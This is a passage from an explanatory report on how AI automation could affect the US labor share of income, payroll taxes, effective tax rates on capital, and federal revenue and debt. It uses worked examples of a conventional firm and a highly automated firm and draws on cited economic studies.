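The Bureau's 1980s average comes from Scheid and its 2025 figure from Fortune (2026). Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) gives the two older Commerce figures. According to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026), 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of US income. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) measures the same fall against GDP. GDP and gross domestic income are equal in principle, but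 statisticians estimate them from different records.

The Bureau's measure peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, according to *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026). Small movements call for some caution because the figures are revised. The Bureau first put the share for early 2026 at 54.1 percent and later revised it to 53.7, a change nearly half as large as the following quarter's drop to 52.8 percent.

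Labor shares have fallen abroad too. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) notes that the economists Karabarbounis and Neiman documented a global decline since the early 1980s. The International Labour Organization's *World Employment and Social Outlook: September 2024 Update* put the worldwide share at 52.4 percent, 1.6 points lower than in 2004. That figure covers whole economies and includes the self-employed, so it isn't directly comparable with either American measure.

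### Problems of measurement

The Bureau's assumption about self-employed people's hourly pay can be far from the truth. If employees in the sector earn $40 an hour and a shopkeeper works 2,000 hours, the Bureau counts $80,000 as pay, whether the shop earned $60,000 or $300,000. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) attributes about a third of the decline up to then to a growing understatement of self-employed people's labor income.

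Owners who work in their own companies can often choose whether to take their income as salary or as profit, and American tax law often favors profit. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2022), in *The Rise of Pass-Throughs and the Decline of the Labor Share*, estimated that this relabeling explains about a third of the fall in the corporate labor share between 1978 and 2017. Relabeling matters a lot for medical practices and law firms but very little for Firm B, whose founder takes $1 million for a job that pays $12 million at Firm A. Counting $12 million as the founder's pay would raise Firm B's labor share only to 3.8 percent.

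Statisticians generally count stock pay as wages only when shares vest or employees exercise their options, and they never count later gains in the shares as wages. Anthropic's employees held shares and options worth $232.5 billion at the offering price, while American nonfarm businesses produce roughly $24 trillion a year. If all of that stock became wages in a single year, it would raise the national labor share by about one percentage point. The actual effect will be smaller because the stock vests over several years and employees pay to exercise options. Still, one AI company could noticeably raise the labor share while its products replace workers elsewhere.

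Counting intangible spending as investment lowers the labor share. American statisticians used to treat software and research as running costs, but they now count both as investment, which adds to value added. Suppose $80 million of Firm A's wages goes to staff who write software for its own use. Counting that software as investment raises value added to $880 million and lowers the labor share from 75 to 68 percent, although nobody's pay has changed. Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng (2020), in *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital*, found that this treatment accounts for the entire long-run American decline. The decline is still real, because the owners own the software and can earn money from it for years.

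These estimates cover different periods and sectors, and they overlap, so adding them together would explain more than 100 percent of the decline.

### Depreciation and short-lived chips

Subtracting depreciation from value added gives the net labor share. Firm A's is $600 million out of $750 million, or 80 percent, and Firm B's is $10 million out of $410 million, or 2.4 percent. The net share equals the gross share divided by 1 − d, where d is depreciation as a fraction of gross value added. Depreciation is about 6 percent of Firm A's gross value added and 25 percent of Firm B's, so subtracting it raises Firm A's labor share by a fifteenth and Firm B's by a third.

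The same formula applies to a country. If depreciation were 15 percent of value added, a gross labor share of 52.8 percent would be a net share of 62.1 percent. If depreciation were 20 percent, the net share would be 66 percent.

AI hardware raises d because it wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. A trillion dollars of buildings that last twenty years depreciates by $50 billion a year, while a trillion dollars of chips that last five years depreciates by $200 billion. The extra $150 billion lowers the gross labor share if businesses earn enough to cover it, even though that money only replaces old chips and doesn't make owners richer.

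This effect is now large enough to matter. *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that American net imports of large computers, mostly AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. If imports continue at that rate and the computers last five years, each year's purchases would add $90 billion to annual depreciation, or about 0.4 percent of nonfarm business output. After five years, annual depreciation on these computers would be nearly 2 percent of today's output. The gap between the gross and net labor shares will therefore widen.

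### How an average hides automated firms

The national labor share is an average weighted by value added, so highly automated firms barely affect it while they are small. A hundred companies like Firm B would produce $55 billion of value added, about 0.2 percent of the nonfarm business total. If they replaced average businesses, they would lower a national share of 53 percent by about 0.1 point, a quarter of the Bureau's revision for early 2026.

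About 850 such companies would lower the labor share by one percentage point. If they produced a fifth of all value added, the share would fall to about 43 percent, a drop large enough to see in the average itself. A table of how much value added comes from firms with very low labor shares would show the change much earlier.

### Why the share fell before AI

The average can also fall for reasons that have little to do with automation, and economists have argued about them for years.

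The case that automation lowered the labor share rests partly on studies of industrial robots. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* summarizes Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that one more robot per thousand workers in the United States reduced the proportion of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. This is good evidence that machines can hurt workers in the places that adopt them, but weaker evidence about the national decline in the labor share, since robots are concentrated in a few industries. Elsby and colleagues found limited support in American data for the idea that cheaper equipment had replaced labor, and thought labor-intensive production moving abroad was a more promising explanation. GDN Online also lists globalization among the causes, along with weaker unions.

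A second explanation is the growth of very large firms. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) found that the decline came mostly from sales shifting toward companies whose labor shares were already low. The typical firm's labor share changed much less. These companies may be more productive and so need fewer workers for each dollar of sales.

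Market power is a less flattering explanation for similar facts. If a company raises its prices and pays its staff the same, profit rises and the labor share falls, even if the company installs no new machines. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that American firms charged 21 percent more than the cost of producing one extra unit in 1980 and 61 percent more in recent years. Such estimates depend heavily on which expenses count toward that cost. Large size and market power are also hard to separate, because a firm that grows by being efficient may later use its position to raise prices.

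By the Commerce measure, employees' share of income fell by 6.6 percentage points between 1980 and the third quarter of 2025. The share of corporate profits rose by 4.5 points, from 7.2 to 11.7 percent, so other kinds of income must have gained the rest.

*The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* (Long 2026), published by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, emphasizes these other kinds of income. From early 2015 to early 2026, wages and salaries grew 68 percent, while rental income grew 92 percent and taxes on production and imports, including tariffs, grew 87 percent. Much of the rental income is the rent homeowners save by living in their own homes, and the taxes go to the government. Both points are fair, but the homeowner point applies only to the Commerce measure, because the Bureau leaves out owner-occupied housing.

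Long's argument about profits is weaker, because the profit companies retain still belongs to shareholders, even when it finances useful investment. After-tax corporate profits grew 113 percent, but dividends and interest grew only 52 percent because companies kept much of the money to reinvest. Long concludes from this that shareholders are not receiving a growing share.

### Has AI lowered it yet?

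Scheid credits AI with part of the rise in productivity that accompanied the labor share's record low. But Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the low share mostly predate the AI boom and come from older automation, cost cutting and ordinary investment.

Rising prices explain part of the latest fall in the labor share. The share equals hourly pay divided by the value of an hour's output, so it falls whenever pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hourly pay in the business sector rose 3.5 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, while productivity rose 2.1 percent and the price of output rose 4.7 percent. Pay would have had to rise 6.9 percent to keep the share steady.

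In the second quarter alone, rising prices accounted for most of the fall in the labor share. At annual rates, prices rose 7.4 percent, hourly pay 2.4 percent and productivity only 1.2 percent. Hours worked rose slightly. If AI had suddenly replaced large numbers of workers, we would expect hours to fall and productivity to jump. Roytburg mentions oil-driven inflation that spring and summer, which would have raised energy companies' profits even without AI.

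The third quarter fits the AI explanation better. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reports that pay per unit of output fell at an annual rate of 0.7 percent while productivity grew strongly. The labor share of the whole business sector fell at an annual rate of 2.9 percent, according to FRED's *Business Sector* (2026). But productivity growth varies widely from quarter to quarter. Productivity fell at a 1 percent rate in early 2025 and rose at a 5.2 percent rate two quarters later.

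There is still little direct research on AI's effect on the labor share. Growiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minniti and others, which found that AI development lowers the labor share across European regions. But developing AI is different from using it, and a region with many AI developers might have a low labor share because it has many profitable software companies.

The timing suggests that most of any effect AI has on the labor share is still to come. The share began falling decades before firms used AI, and *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites a Census survey in which only 18 percent of American firms used it between November 2025 and January 2026. Weighted by employment, the figure was 32 percent, because large firms use AI more.

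### A lower share can come with higher wages

Average pay equals the labor share times output per worker. If output per worker is $200,000 and the labor share is 60 percent, average pay is $120,000. If automation raises output per worker to $260,000 and lowers the labor share to 50 percent, average pay rises to $130,000, while owners' income per worker rises from $80,000 to $130,000.

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that automation has normally raised wages while reducing the labor share. They prove that in a competitive economy, wages are highest at a particular labor share, which depends only on the amount of capital per worker. When the labor share is above that level, further automation reduces it but raises wages. They estimate that the share is above its wage-maximizing level in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, and that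 its decline accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

The assumption of competition matters a lot. If the labor share falls because firms with market power raise their prices, real wages can fall too. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, the labor share in American business fell and real hourly pay dropped by 0.3 percent.

*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) distinguishes a falling labor share from falling wages using the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace people when it gets cheaper. AI growth reduces the labor share if the elasticity is above 1, but reduces wages only above a second, higher threshold. In the paper's main example, where the elasticity is between the two thresholds, 10 percent more AI lowers the labor share from 53 to about 52.5 percent while wages rise.

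### How far could the share fall?

Growiec and colleagues expect a precipitous fall once AI can do every essential task without people. A simplified version of their model shows why substitution matters so much. Let H be the amount of human thinking and AI the amount of machine thinking. People's part of the income from thinking is then

H^ω / (H^ω + AI^ω),

where ω is higher the more easily AI replaces people. If H and AI both start at 1, people get half. Now let AI grow a hundredfold. With ω at 0.5, which makes AI a good substitute, people's part drops to 9 percent. With ω at −1, which makes AI a tool that needs a person to use it, their part rises to 99 percent, because human attention has become the scarce ingredient. Physical capital takes its portion of national income in both cases, so the labor share would be lower than these figures.

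In the intermediate case, AI does some essential tasks alone, while others still need people. Wages for the remaining human tasks could then rise a lot. The outcome depends on whether those tasks survive and how many people they employ.

Korinek and Lockwood consider the extreme case, in which the labor share approaches zero. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, calls it a "useful provocation" and notes that the economist Daron Acemoglu has forecast much slower and perhaps more limited displacement. Weinzierl adds that if output boomed, workers might earn as much as before even with a far smaller share. Daco thinks the labor share could fall below even 50 percent, as long as the gains keep going to capital and a limited number of firms.

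ITIF's *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* argues that displaced workers rarely leave the labor market for good, but move to other occupations, including new ones that the technology creates. In the data ITIF uses, the labor share mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent from the 1950s to 2023, through the arrival of computers and the internet, and fell by an average of only 0.1 percent a year. ITIF focuses mainly on government revenue, and it thinks a fall in the labor share large enough to reduce revenue for long is close to implausible.

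History supports ITIF's view about jobs, but new jobs don't necessarily protect the labor share. Suppose 1,000 people lose jobs that paid $100,000 and all find new ones that pay $60,000. Employment is unchanged, but total wages have fallen by $40 million, and the labor share falls further if the automated firms produce more than before. Something like this may already have happened, since unemployment was relatively low when the labor share hit its record low (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*). The Bureau's figure fell by about 1.8 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, far faster than ITIF's historical average, although the price surge accounts for some of that.

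### Data that could settle it

National totals can't settle the disagreement between ITIF and Growiec and colleagues, because both accounts are consistent with a moderate fall in the labor share and low unemployment. It would help most if the Census Bureau matched its survey of AI use with the same firms' payrolls and value added. Researchers could then compare firms that adopted AI with similar firms that adopted it later. If the labor share dropped within the adopting firms while their prices stayed close to cost, automation would be the likely cause. If each firm's labor share held steady but sales moved to a few very large firms, the large-firm explanation would be stronger.

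ITIF's reply needs a different test, one that follows displaced workers through payroll records for several years. To support the reply, most of them would need to have found new jobs, and their new pay would need to keep pace with output per worker across the economy. If pay lagged behind, the labor share would keep falling even with everyone at work.

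## What do payroll taxes miss when software does the work?

Payroll taxes miss nearly all the income of a highly automated firm, because such a firm pays hardly any wages. Firm A, the conventional company with 5,000 workers, generates about $92 million a year in American payroll taxes, while Firm B, with the same revenue but only twenty workers, generates about $0.8 million. Governments also tax profit, so the total loss of tax revenue is smaller than this difference and depends on what the owners do with the profit.

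### How American payroll taxes work

The larger of the two main federal payroll taxes funds Social Security, the public pension and disability system. According to the Social Security Administration's *Automatic Determinations*, employer and employee each pay 6.2 percent of the employee's wages up to $184,500 in 2026, so neither pays more than $11,439 that year for any one worker. The ceiling will rise to $192,300 in 2027, according to HRMorning's *SSA Bumps Up Social Security Taxable Wage Base For 2027* (2026).

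The other tax pays for Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. Employer and employee each pay 1.45 percent of all wages, and a single employee pays another 0.9 percent on wages above $200,000. The figures here exclude the small taxes employers also pay for unemployment insurance.

On a $100,000 wage, the employer and employee together pay $15,300, or 15.3 percent. On Firm B's median wage of $450,000, they pay $38,178, or 8.5 percent. On the $12 million that Firm A pays its chief executive, they pay 4 percent.

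Payroll tax revenue can fall even when total wages don't, because of the ceiling. Suppose a company replaces ten clerks earning $45,000 each with software and one specialist earning $450,000. Total wages stay the same, but the payroll tax drops from $68,850 to $38,178. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) describe the same effect nationally in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* If income shifts toward high earners, payroll tax revenue falls but income tax revenue rises, because income tax rates increase with income. They expect the government to gain overall, since the top fifth of households paid 25.9 percent of their income in federal taxes in 2022, compared with 20.6 percent for all households.

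Payroll taxes bring in 36 percent of federal revenue in the United States. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, social security contributions (payroll taxes under another name) bring in roughly a quarter of all tax revenue, including state and local taxes. The share varies widely, and Denmark raises almost nothing this way. But most OECD countries tax labor income considerably more than capital income, according to *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues. Even a country without payroll taxes can therefore lose revenue when wages turn into profit.

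The company that replaced 850 service workers with software had paid them $34 million in wages. Payroll taxes on those wages came to $5.2 million, and the workers probably paid about $2 million in federal income tax. If the whole $34 million became taxable profit, the 21 percent corporate tax would raise $7.1 million, so the federal government would collect about as much as before. But corporate tax goes into general revenue, so Social Security would lose the $4.2 million it had received from payroll taxes on those wages.

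That calculation assumes the company keeps the savings. If competition forces it to cut prices, there is no extra profit to tax, and customers owe no income tax on the money they save. If the savings go to a foreign software supplier, another country may get to tax them.

### The total tax on each firm

The next table adds the other main federal taxes for Firm A and Firm B. It uses assumed income tax rates of 15 percent of wages at Firm A and 30 percent at Firm B, where people earn much more. For dividends, it uses the top federal rate of 23.8 percent.

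| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | $800m | $550m |
| Payroll taxes | $91.8m | $0.8m |
| Income tax on wages | $90.0m | $3.0m |
| Corporate tax on profit | $31.5m | $84.0m |
| **Total if the firm keeps its profit** | **$213.3m** | **$87.8m** |
| As a share of value added | 27% | 16% |
| Tax on dividends if it pays out all its profit | $28.2m | $75.2m |
| **Total if it pays out all its profit** | **$241.5m** | **$163.0m** |
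| As a share of value added | 30% | 30% |

The gap between the two firms disappears if shareholders receive all the profit and pay the full rate on it. But many companies keep much of their profit, and shareholders then owe no tax on it until they sell their shares. If they die first, their heirs owe no US income tax on the gain made before the death.

Many shareholders, including pension funds and individual retirement accounts, also pay no tax on dividends when they receive them. If only the founder's 40 percent stake were taxable, Firm B's total tax would be 21 percent of its value added instead of 30 percent. With the same mix of shareholders, Firm A's would be 28 percent.

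Full expensing, deducting the whole cost of an investment in the year it is made, can reduce the corporate tax too. If Firm B spent its $400 million profit on computers, it could deduct the full amount and owe no corporate tax that year. The total tax would then be $3.8 million, less than 1 percent of value added. Firm B would owe much of the corporate tax later, because it could not deduct depreciation on those computers while they produced income.

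The table treats all of Firm A's wages as below the Social Security ceiling, which overstates the tax on the chief executive's pay alone by about $1.4 million. It also doesn't subtract the employer's half of the payroll tax from profit. Subtracting it from Firm A's $150 million profit would lower the firm's corporate tax and bring its first total to about 25 percent of value added. The table leaves out state taxes and the taxes paid by the companies that receive Firm B's $350 million for compute and models.

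Firm B also looks more lightly taxed than it is because depreciation makes up a quarter of its value added. After subtracting depreciation from value added, the total tax rates are 28 percent for Firm A and 21 percent for Firm B if they keep their profit, and 32 and 40 percent if they pay it all out to taxable shareholders. Profit can therefore be taxed more heavily than ordinary wages, but only when it goes to people who owe tax on it.

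The lower tax on capital income still matters a great deal for the country as a whole. Iselin and Nunn (2026) estimate in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* that rapid AI growth would add roughly twice as much revenue if labor kept its 2026 share of income.

### Does the tax code favor machines over people?

A company deciding whether to buy a machine cares about the tax on that investment, which can be far below 21 percent. Economists measure this tax with the marginal effective tax rate, the share of a new investment's lifetime return that goes to tax. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) gives the formula (ρ − s)/ρ, where ρ is the pre-tax return a barely worthwhile investment must earn and s is the after-tax return savers require. If savers require 6 percent and the investment must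 earn 8 percent to provide it, the rate is 25 percent.

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that labor faced an effective tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent. The rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax cuts. More generous depreciation deductions accounted for about half of the decline. They concluded that the tax system encouraged companies to automate work even when the machines were barely cheaper than the people.

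In their model, the best tax rates would be about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Adopting them would raise employment by 4 percent but the labor share by only 0.8 percentage points. The labor share has fallen by far more than that since the 1980s, so even if the tax code does favor machines, adopting the model's rates would reverse little of the decline.

In 2025 Congress made full expensing permanent for equipment and software. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how the law changed effective tax rates for corporations that finance investment with a typical mix of debt and equity.

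| Type of investment | Before the 2025 law | After |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Prepackaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |
| Factories | 23.5% | 1.8% |
| Commercial and health care buildings | 22.2% | 22.1% |

The "before" column uses the rules for early 2025, when companies could immediately deduct only 40 percent of the cost of equipment. A negative rate is a subsidy. Research gets one because companies can claim a tax credit as well as an immediate deduction.

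Full expensing has this effect because the government effectively pays part of the cost. Suppose a company spends $100 on a server that lasts one year, and its investors require an 8 percent return. Deducting the cost at once saves $21 in tax, so the server costs the company $79. A year later the server brings in $108, the government takes 21 percent, and the company keeps $85.32. That is 8 percent more than $79, so the tax has not reduced the normal return. If the company had to wait until the end of the year to deduct the $100, it would pay tax on the $8 gain and earn only 6.3 percent.

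Under expensing, the government still taxes economic rent. If the server brings in $130, the government collects $27.30. Of this, $22.68 makes up for the $21 it gave up a year earlier, with 8 percent interest. The remaining $4.62 is 21 percent of the $22 of rent. Watson's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers* defends expensing because it taxes the rent and leaves the normal return untaxed.

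### The critics' case

In *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, Michel denies that expensing is a subsidy. Companies deduct wages in full in the year they pay them, so he sees the same rule for machines as equal treatment. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu adds that companies historically had to spread deductions for equipment over several years, which made the deductions worth less, and that most long-lived assets still face this penalty.

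ITEP, a research group that favors higher taxes on corporations and the wealthy, makes the opposite comparison. A company that spends $500,000 on a machine can generally deduct the cost immediately, while one that pays a worker $500,000 over ten years deducts the wages over ten years. Michel's argument is stronger, because a company that buys the machine with its own money also pays for it immediately, so in both cases the company takes the deduction when it pays.

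The argument changes if the company borrows to buy the machine, because it then deducts the full cost at once, pays over several years, and deducts the interest as well. The Congressional Research Service puts the effective tax rate on equipment at 9.3 percent when shareholders finance it and −21.2 percent when lenders do. The rate is lower with debt partly because many lenders owe no tax on the interest they receive. Equal treatment therefore poorly describes the taxation of data center chips bought with debt.

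Michel also compares the top federal rates on wages and corporate profit, which are almost the same. The top rate on wages is 40.8 percent. The top rate on profit is 39.8 percent, because the company pays 21 percent and the shareholder pays 23.8 percent of what remains. He cites a Treasury estimate that the average federal rate on labor is 17 percent, well below the range that Acemoglu and colleagues give. Their rate is higher partly because it includes state income taxes, as Acemoglu told MIT News.

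Watson points out that the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman found labor taxes only slightly higher than capital taxes in 2018. Their finding is compatible with a tax rate near 5 percent on new equipment, because they measured the average tax on all capital income, including rent and profits from old investments. The average rate matters more for how much revenue the government gets from a firm like Firm B, while the marginal rate on new equipment matters more for whether Firm A buys the software that would make it resemble Firm B.

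Eric Zwick and Lawrence Katz, who commented on the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues, had more technical objections. Zwick doubted the 10 percent estimate for the 2010s because it relied partly on taxes collected each year. Immediate deductions lower those taxes at first and raise them later, so the lasting tax rate looks too low in a year with many new deductions. He also questioned the assumption that investment responds to taxes about as much as work does. Acemoglu and colleagues set the response of capital at 0.65, but one earlier study found values between 6 and 14. If capital is that responsive, taxing it more would reduce investment much more than they assumed, and the best rate would be lower. Katz raised a similar concern about capital moving abroad.

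Zwick also cited evidence that companies that bought more equipment because of faster deductions increased their total wages. This is a good reason to doubt that every tax break for machines hurts workers, but it is less reassuring about AI because the equipment in those studies mostly needed people to operate it.

Michel accepts only one significant difference between hiring people and buying machines, which is the employer's payroll tax. An employer owes $7,650 in payroll tax on a $100,000 salary and none on a machine. He argues that this hardly affects the choice, because most economists think employers recover the tax by paying lower wages. Without the tax, the worker would earn more and cost the company about the same. This is less true near the minimum wage, where the law limits how far employers can cut pay.

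Even if Michel is right about the incentive to automate, the government loses both halves of the payroll tax when a company replaces a worker, no matter who was bearing them. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson says in PYMNTS's *A New Idea Is Gaining Ground* (2026) that companies replacing workers with machines pay less tax in total than those that employ people. He thinks correcting this could work better than a new tax on computing.

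### A ceiling on what labor taxes can raise

Raising tax rates on wages could make up for some of the lost revenue, but only up to a point. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that taxes on labor income could raise as a share of national output:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes reduce their take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, a 10 percent cut in take-home pay reduces work by about 5 percent.

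The numerator of the formula is the labor share, since a labor tax can't take more than workers earn. The denominator accounts for people working less as the tax rate, τ, rises. Total wages are proportional to (1 − τ)^(ε(1 − α)). The exponent includes the labor share because scarcer labor earns more per hour, which offsets some of the loss. Revenue is τ times total wages, and it peaks at τ = 1/(1 + ε(1 − α)).

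| Capital share (α) | Tax rate that raises the most | Maximum revenue as a share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 77% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 87% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 10% |

The table uses ε = 0.5. All American taxes total about 25 percent of GDP, so if capital earned 70 percent of income, labor taxes could just about pay for today's government, at a rate of 87 percent. If every firm were like Firm B, the capital share would be 98 percent and the ceiling would be below 2 percent.

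These are theoretical limits that no government would want to reach. With a capital share of 0.4, a labor tax of 77 percent would reduce output by about 36 percent compared with no labor tax. The 46 percent in the table is a share of that smaller output.

Korinek and Lockwood's formula assumes a single flat tax rate, a fixed amount of capital and a labor share that stays the same when people work less. It also assumes that business owners don't relabel their pay as profit. A rate of 87 percent would give them a strong reason to do that, so the real ceiling is probably lower.

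The ceiling applies to revenue as a share of output, not to revenue in dollars. If the capital share rose from 0.4 to 0.7 while output grew by 77 percent, the maximum revenue in dollars would stay the same. At a capital share of 0.9, output would have to grow almost fivefold to keep it there. Korinek and Lockwood accept that AI could raise or lower workers' earnings in dollars. They still think governments would look for other revenue, mainly from consumption taxes, because people judge fairness partly by comparing their income with everyone else's.

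### Other tax rules that depend on payroll

Several tax rules use payroll to measure how much real business a company does, or where it does it. An automated firm pays more tax than a conventional one with the same profit when a rule gives tax breaks for payroll, and less when a rule taxes payroll.

The American pass-through deduction is a tax break that depends on payroll. It lets the owners of partnerships and other businesses outside the corporate tax deduct up to 20 percent of their business income, and Congress made it permanent in 2025. For owners with high incomes, the deduction cannot exceed half of the wages the business pays or, if larger, a quarter of those wages plus 2.5 percent of the original cost of its equipment and buildings.

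If Firm A were a partnership, its owners could deduct the full 20 percent of its profit, or $30 million, because half its wages is $300 million. For Firm B's owners, the full deduction would be $80 million. If Firm B's equipment cost $700 million and lasts five years, which fits its depreciation of $140 million a year, the limit would be $20 million. The owners would lose $60 million of the deduction, which would cost them about $22 million at the top income tax rate of 37 percent. The $350 million that Firm B spends on rented compute and models does not raise the limit.

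The global minimum tax also favors companies with large payrolls. Many countries now require large multinationals to pay at least 15 percent in tax on their profits in each country where they operate. In 2026 a company can exclude profit equal to 9.4 percent of its payroll plus 7.4 percent of the value of its physical assets in that country. Both rates will fall to 5 percent by 2033.

American groups are now exempt from much of this tax, so suppose both firms are European and earn all their profit in a country with no corporate tax. Under the 2033 rates, Firm A's payroll would exempt $30 million, a fifth of its profit, while Firm B's would exempt only $500,000 of its $400 million. Before any exemption for physical assets, Firm A would owe $18 million and Firm B about $60 million. Firm B could lower its tax by owning its servers, which count as physical assets, unlike software.

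Some American states still use payroll to divide up a company's profit for tax. The traditional formula averages the in-state shares of the company's property, payroll and sales. If a state had all of Firm B's payroll, 10 percent of its property and 2 percent of its sales, it could tax 37 percent of the profit, or $149 million. If the twenty employees moved away, it could tax only $16 million. Most states now use sales alone, which avoids this problem because a company can't move its customers. Where the traditional formula still applies and a company has no payroll anywhere, states generally drop payroll and average the other two shares.

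Seattle taxes large employers on what they pay their best-paid staff. When the tax began in 2021, it applied to companies with at least $7 million of payroll in the city and covered employees who earned $150,000 or more. Rates ran from 0.7 to 2.4 percent, and the city has since raised both the rates and the thresholds somewhat. Under the original rules, Firm B would have owed at most 1.7 percent of its $10 million payroll, or $170,000. If it had replaced seven workers on its median wage with software, its payroll would have dropped below $7 million and it would have owed nothing.

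## Would total tax revenue rise or fall?

If AI speeds up economic growth, total US tax revenue will probably rise in dollars, even if wages fall behind profits. It could still fall as a share of GDP, because the federal government usually taxes a dollar of profit less than a dollar of wages. Revenue could also fall in dollars if displaced workers stay out of work and competition keeps profits low. In 2026, economists simulated all of these outcomes, but some measured revenue and others measured government debt, so their results are hard to compare directly.

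### Dollars and shares of GDP

ITIF calculated that the labor share would have to fall from 57 percent to about 52 percent within one year, or to about 21 percent within ten, to push federal revenue below its starting level of $4.7 trillion.

These thresholds are low because ITIF measures revenue in dollars while GDP keeps growing. It taxes labor income at 17 percent, and total revenue also starts at about 17 percent of GDP. With those figures, revenue after t years only matches its starting level if the labor share has fallen to

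1/(1 + g)^t − 0.43,

where g is yearly GDP growth. ITIF's ten-year result implies growth of about 4.5 percent a year, which must include inflation. But a government also needs its revenue to keep up with prices. With 2 percent growth after inflation, the ten-year threshold is 39 percent.

Revenue would fall as a share of GDP long before that. At ITIF's threshold of 21 percent, revenue would be about 11 percent of GDP instead of 17. But ITIF leaves out the extra tax on the profits that replace wages, so it overstates the loss from any given fall in the labor share.

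Iselin and Nunn, of Yale's Budget Lab, a policy research center, do count taxes on profits. In their rapid-growth scenario, federal revenue in 2030 is up to $216 billion, or 3.3 percent, above the projection of the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), Congress's forecasting agency. If income shares stayed fixed, the gain would be about twice as large.

Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* reports that GDP in this scenario also grows by 3.3 percent a year. CBO expects average growth of 1.8 percent, according to Third Way's *How Will AI Impact the Federal Budget*. If the faster growth started in 2027, GDP in 2030 would be about 6 percent higher than CBO projects, but revenue would be only 3.3 percent higher. Revenue would then be about 17 percent of GDP instead of 17.5 percent. The extra $216 billion in revenue would cover only a tenth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that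 CBO projects for that year.

### Debt depends on spending too

CBO expects federal debt to rise from 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 175 percent in 2056. Dynan and colleagues estimated how AI would change the 2056 figure in four scenarios if Congress did not change its policies. In all four, AI makes total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labor and capital, grow faster.

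| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Loss of workers | Who gets the extra income | GDP after 30 years | Debt after 30 years, in points of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared growth | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion to income | 16% higher | 39 lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | The top fifth of households | 16% higher | 49 lower |
| Job losses | 0.5 points | 2% | The top fifth | 16% higher | 49 lower |
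| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Owners in the top fifth | 35% higher | 49 lower |

Debt still ends up far above today's level, at 136 percent of GDP with shared growth and 126 percent in the other scenarios.

With shared growth, 30 of the 39 points come from spending growing more slowly than GDP, and only 2 from revenue growing faster than GDP. The other 7 combine the effects of a larger economy and higher interest rates on existing debt.

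Tax revenue can rise in dollars even when it stays constant as a share of GDP. Suppose an economy produces $100, and its government collects $20 and spends $25, so it borrows $5. Output then grows to $116. The government still collects 20 percent, which is now $23.20. If it still spends $25, it borrows only $1.80. The improvement comes entirely from the extra $3.20 in taxes, but as a share of GDP, revenue hasn't changed and spending has fallen from 25 to 21.6 percent. If spending had grown with the economy to $29, the government would be borrowing $5.80, which is still 5 percent of GDP.

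Federal spending lags behind growth for several reasons. Once people retire, their Social Security benefits rise with prices, so faster wage growth doesn't increase them. Higher incomes make some people ineligible for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Spending that Congress approves each year, such as defense and research, equaled 6.1 percent of GDP in 2025 and shrinks to 4.5 percent by 2056, largely because CBO's projections tie it to inflation alone for most of the first decade. Revenue rises by just 0.14 percent of GDP, mainly because income growth moves people into higher tax brackets.

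Dynan and colleagues warn that part of the improvement may be illusory. Over the past six decades, federal revenue has shown no trend relative to GDP, and neither has most spending outside the big health and retirement programs. If Congress let all spending grow with GDP, the 39-point improvement would shrink to about 9 points. Dynan and colleagues also assume that faster growth raises interest rates. Without that increase, debt would be another 12 points lower.

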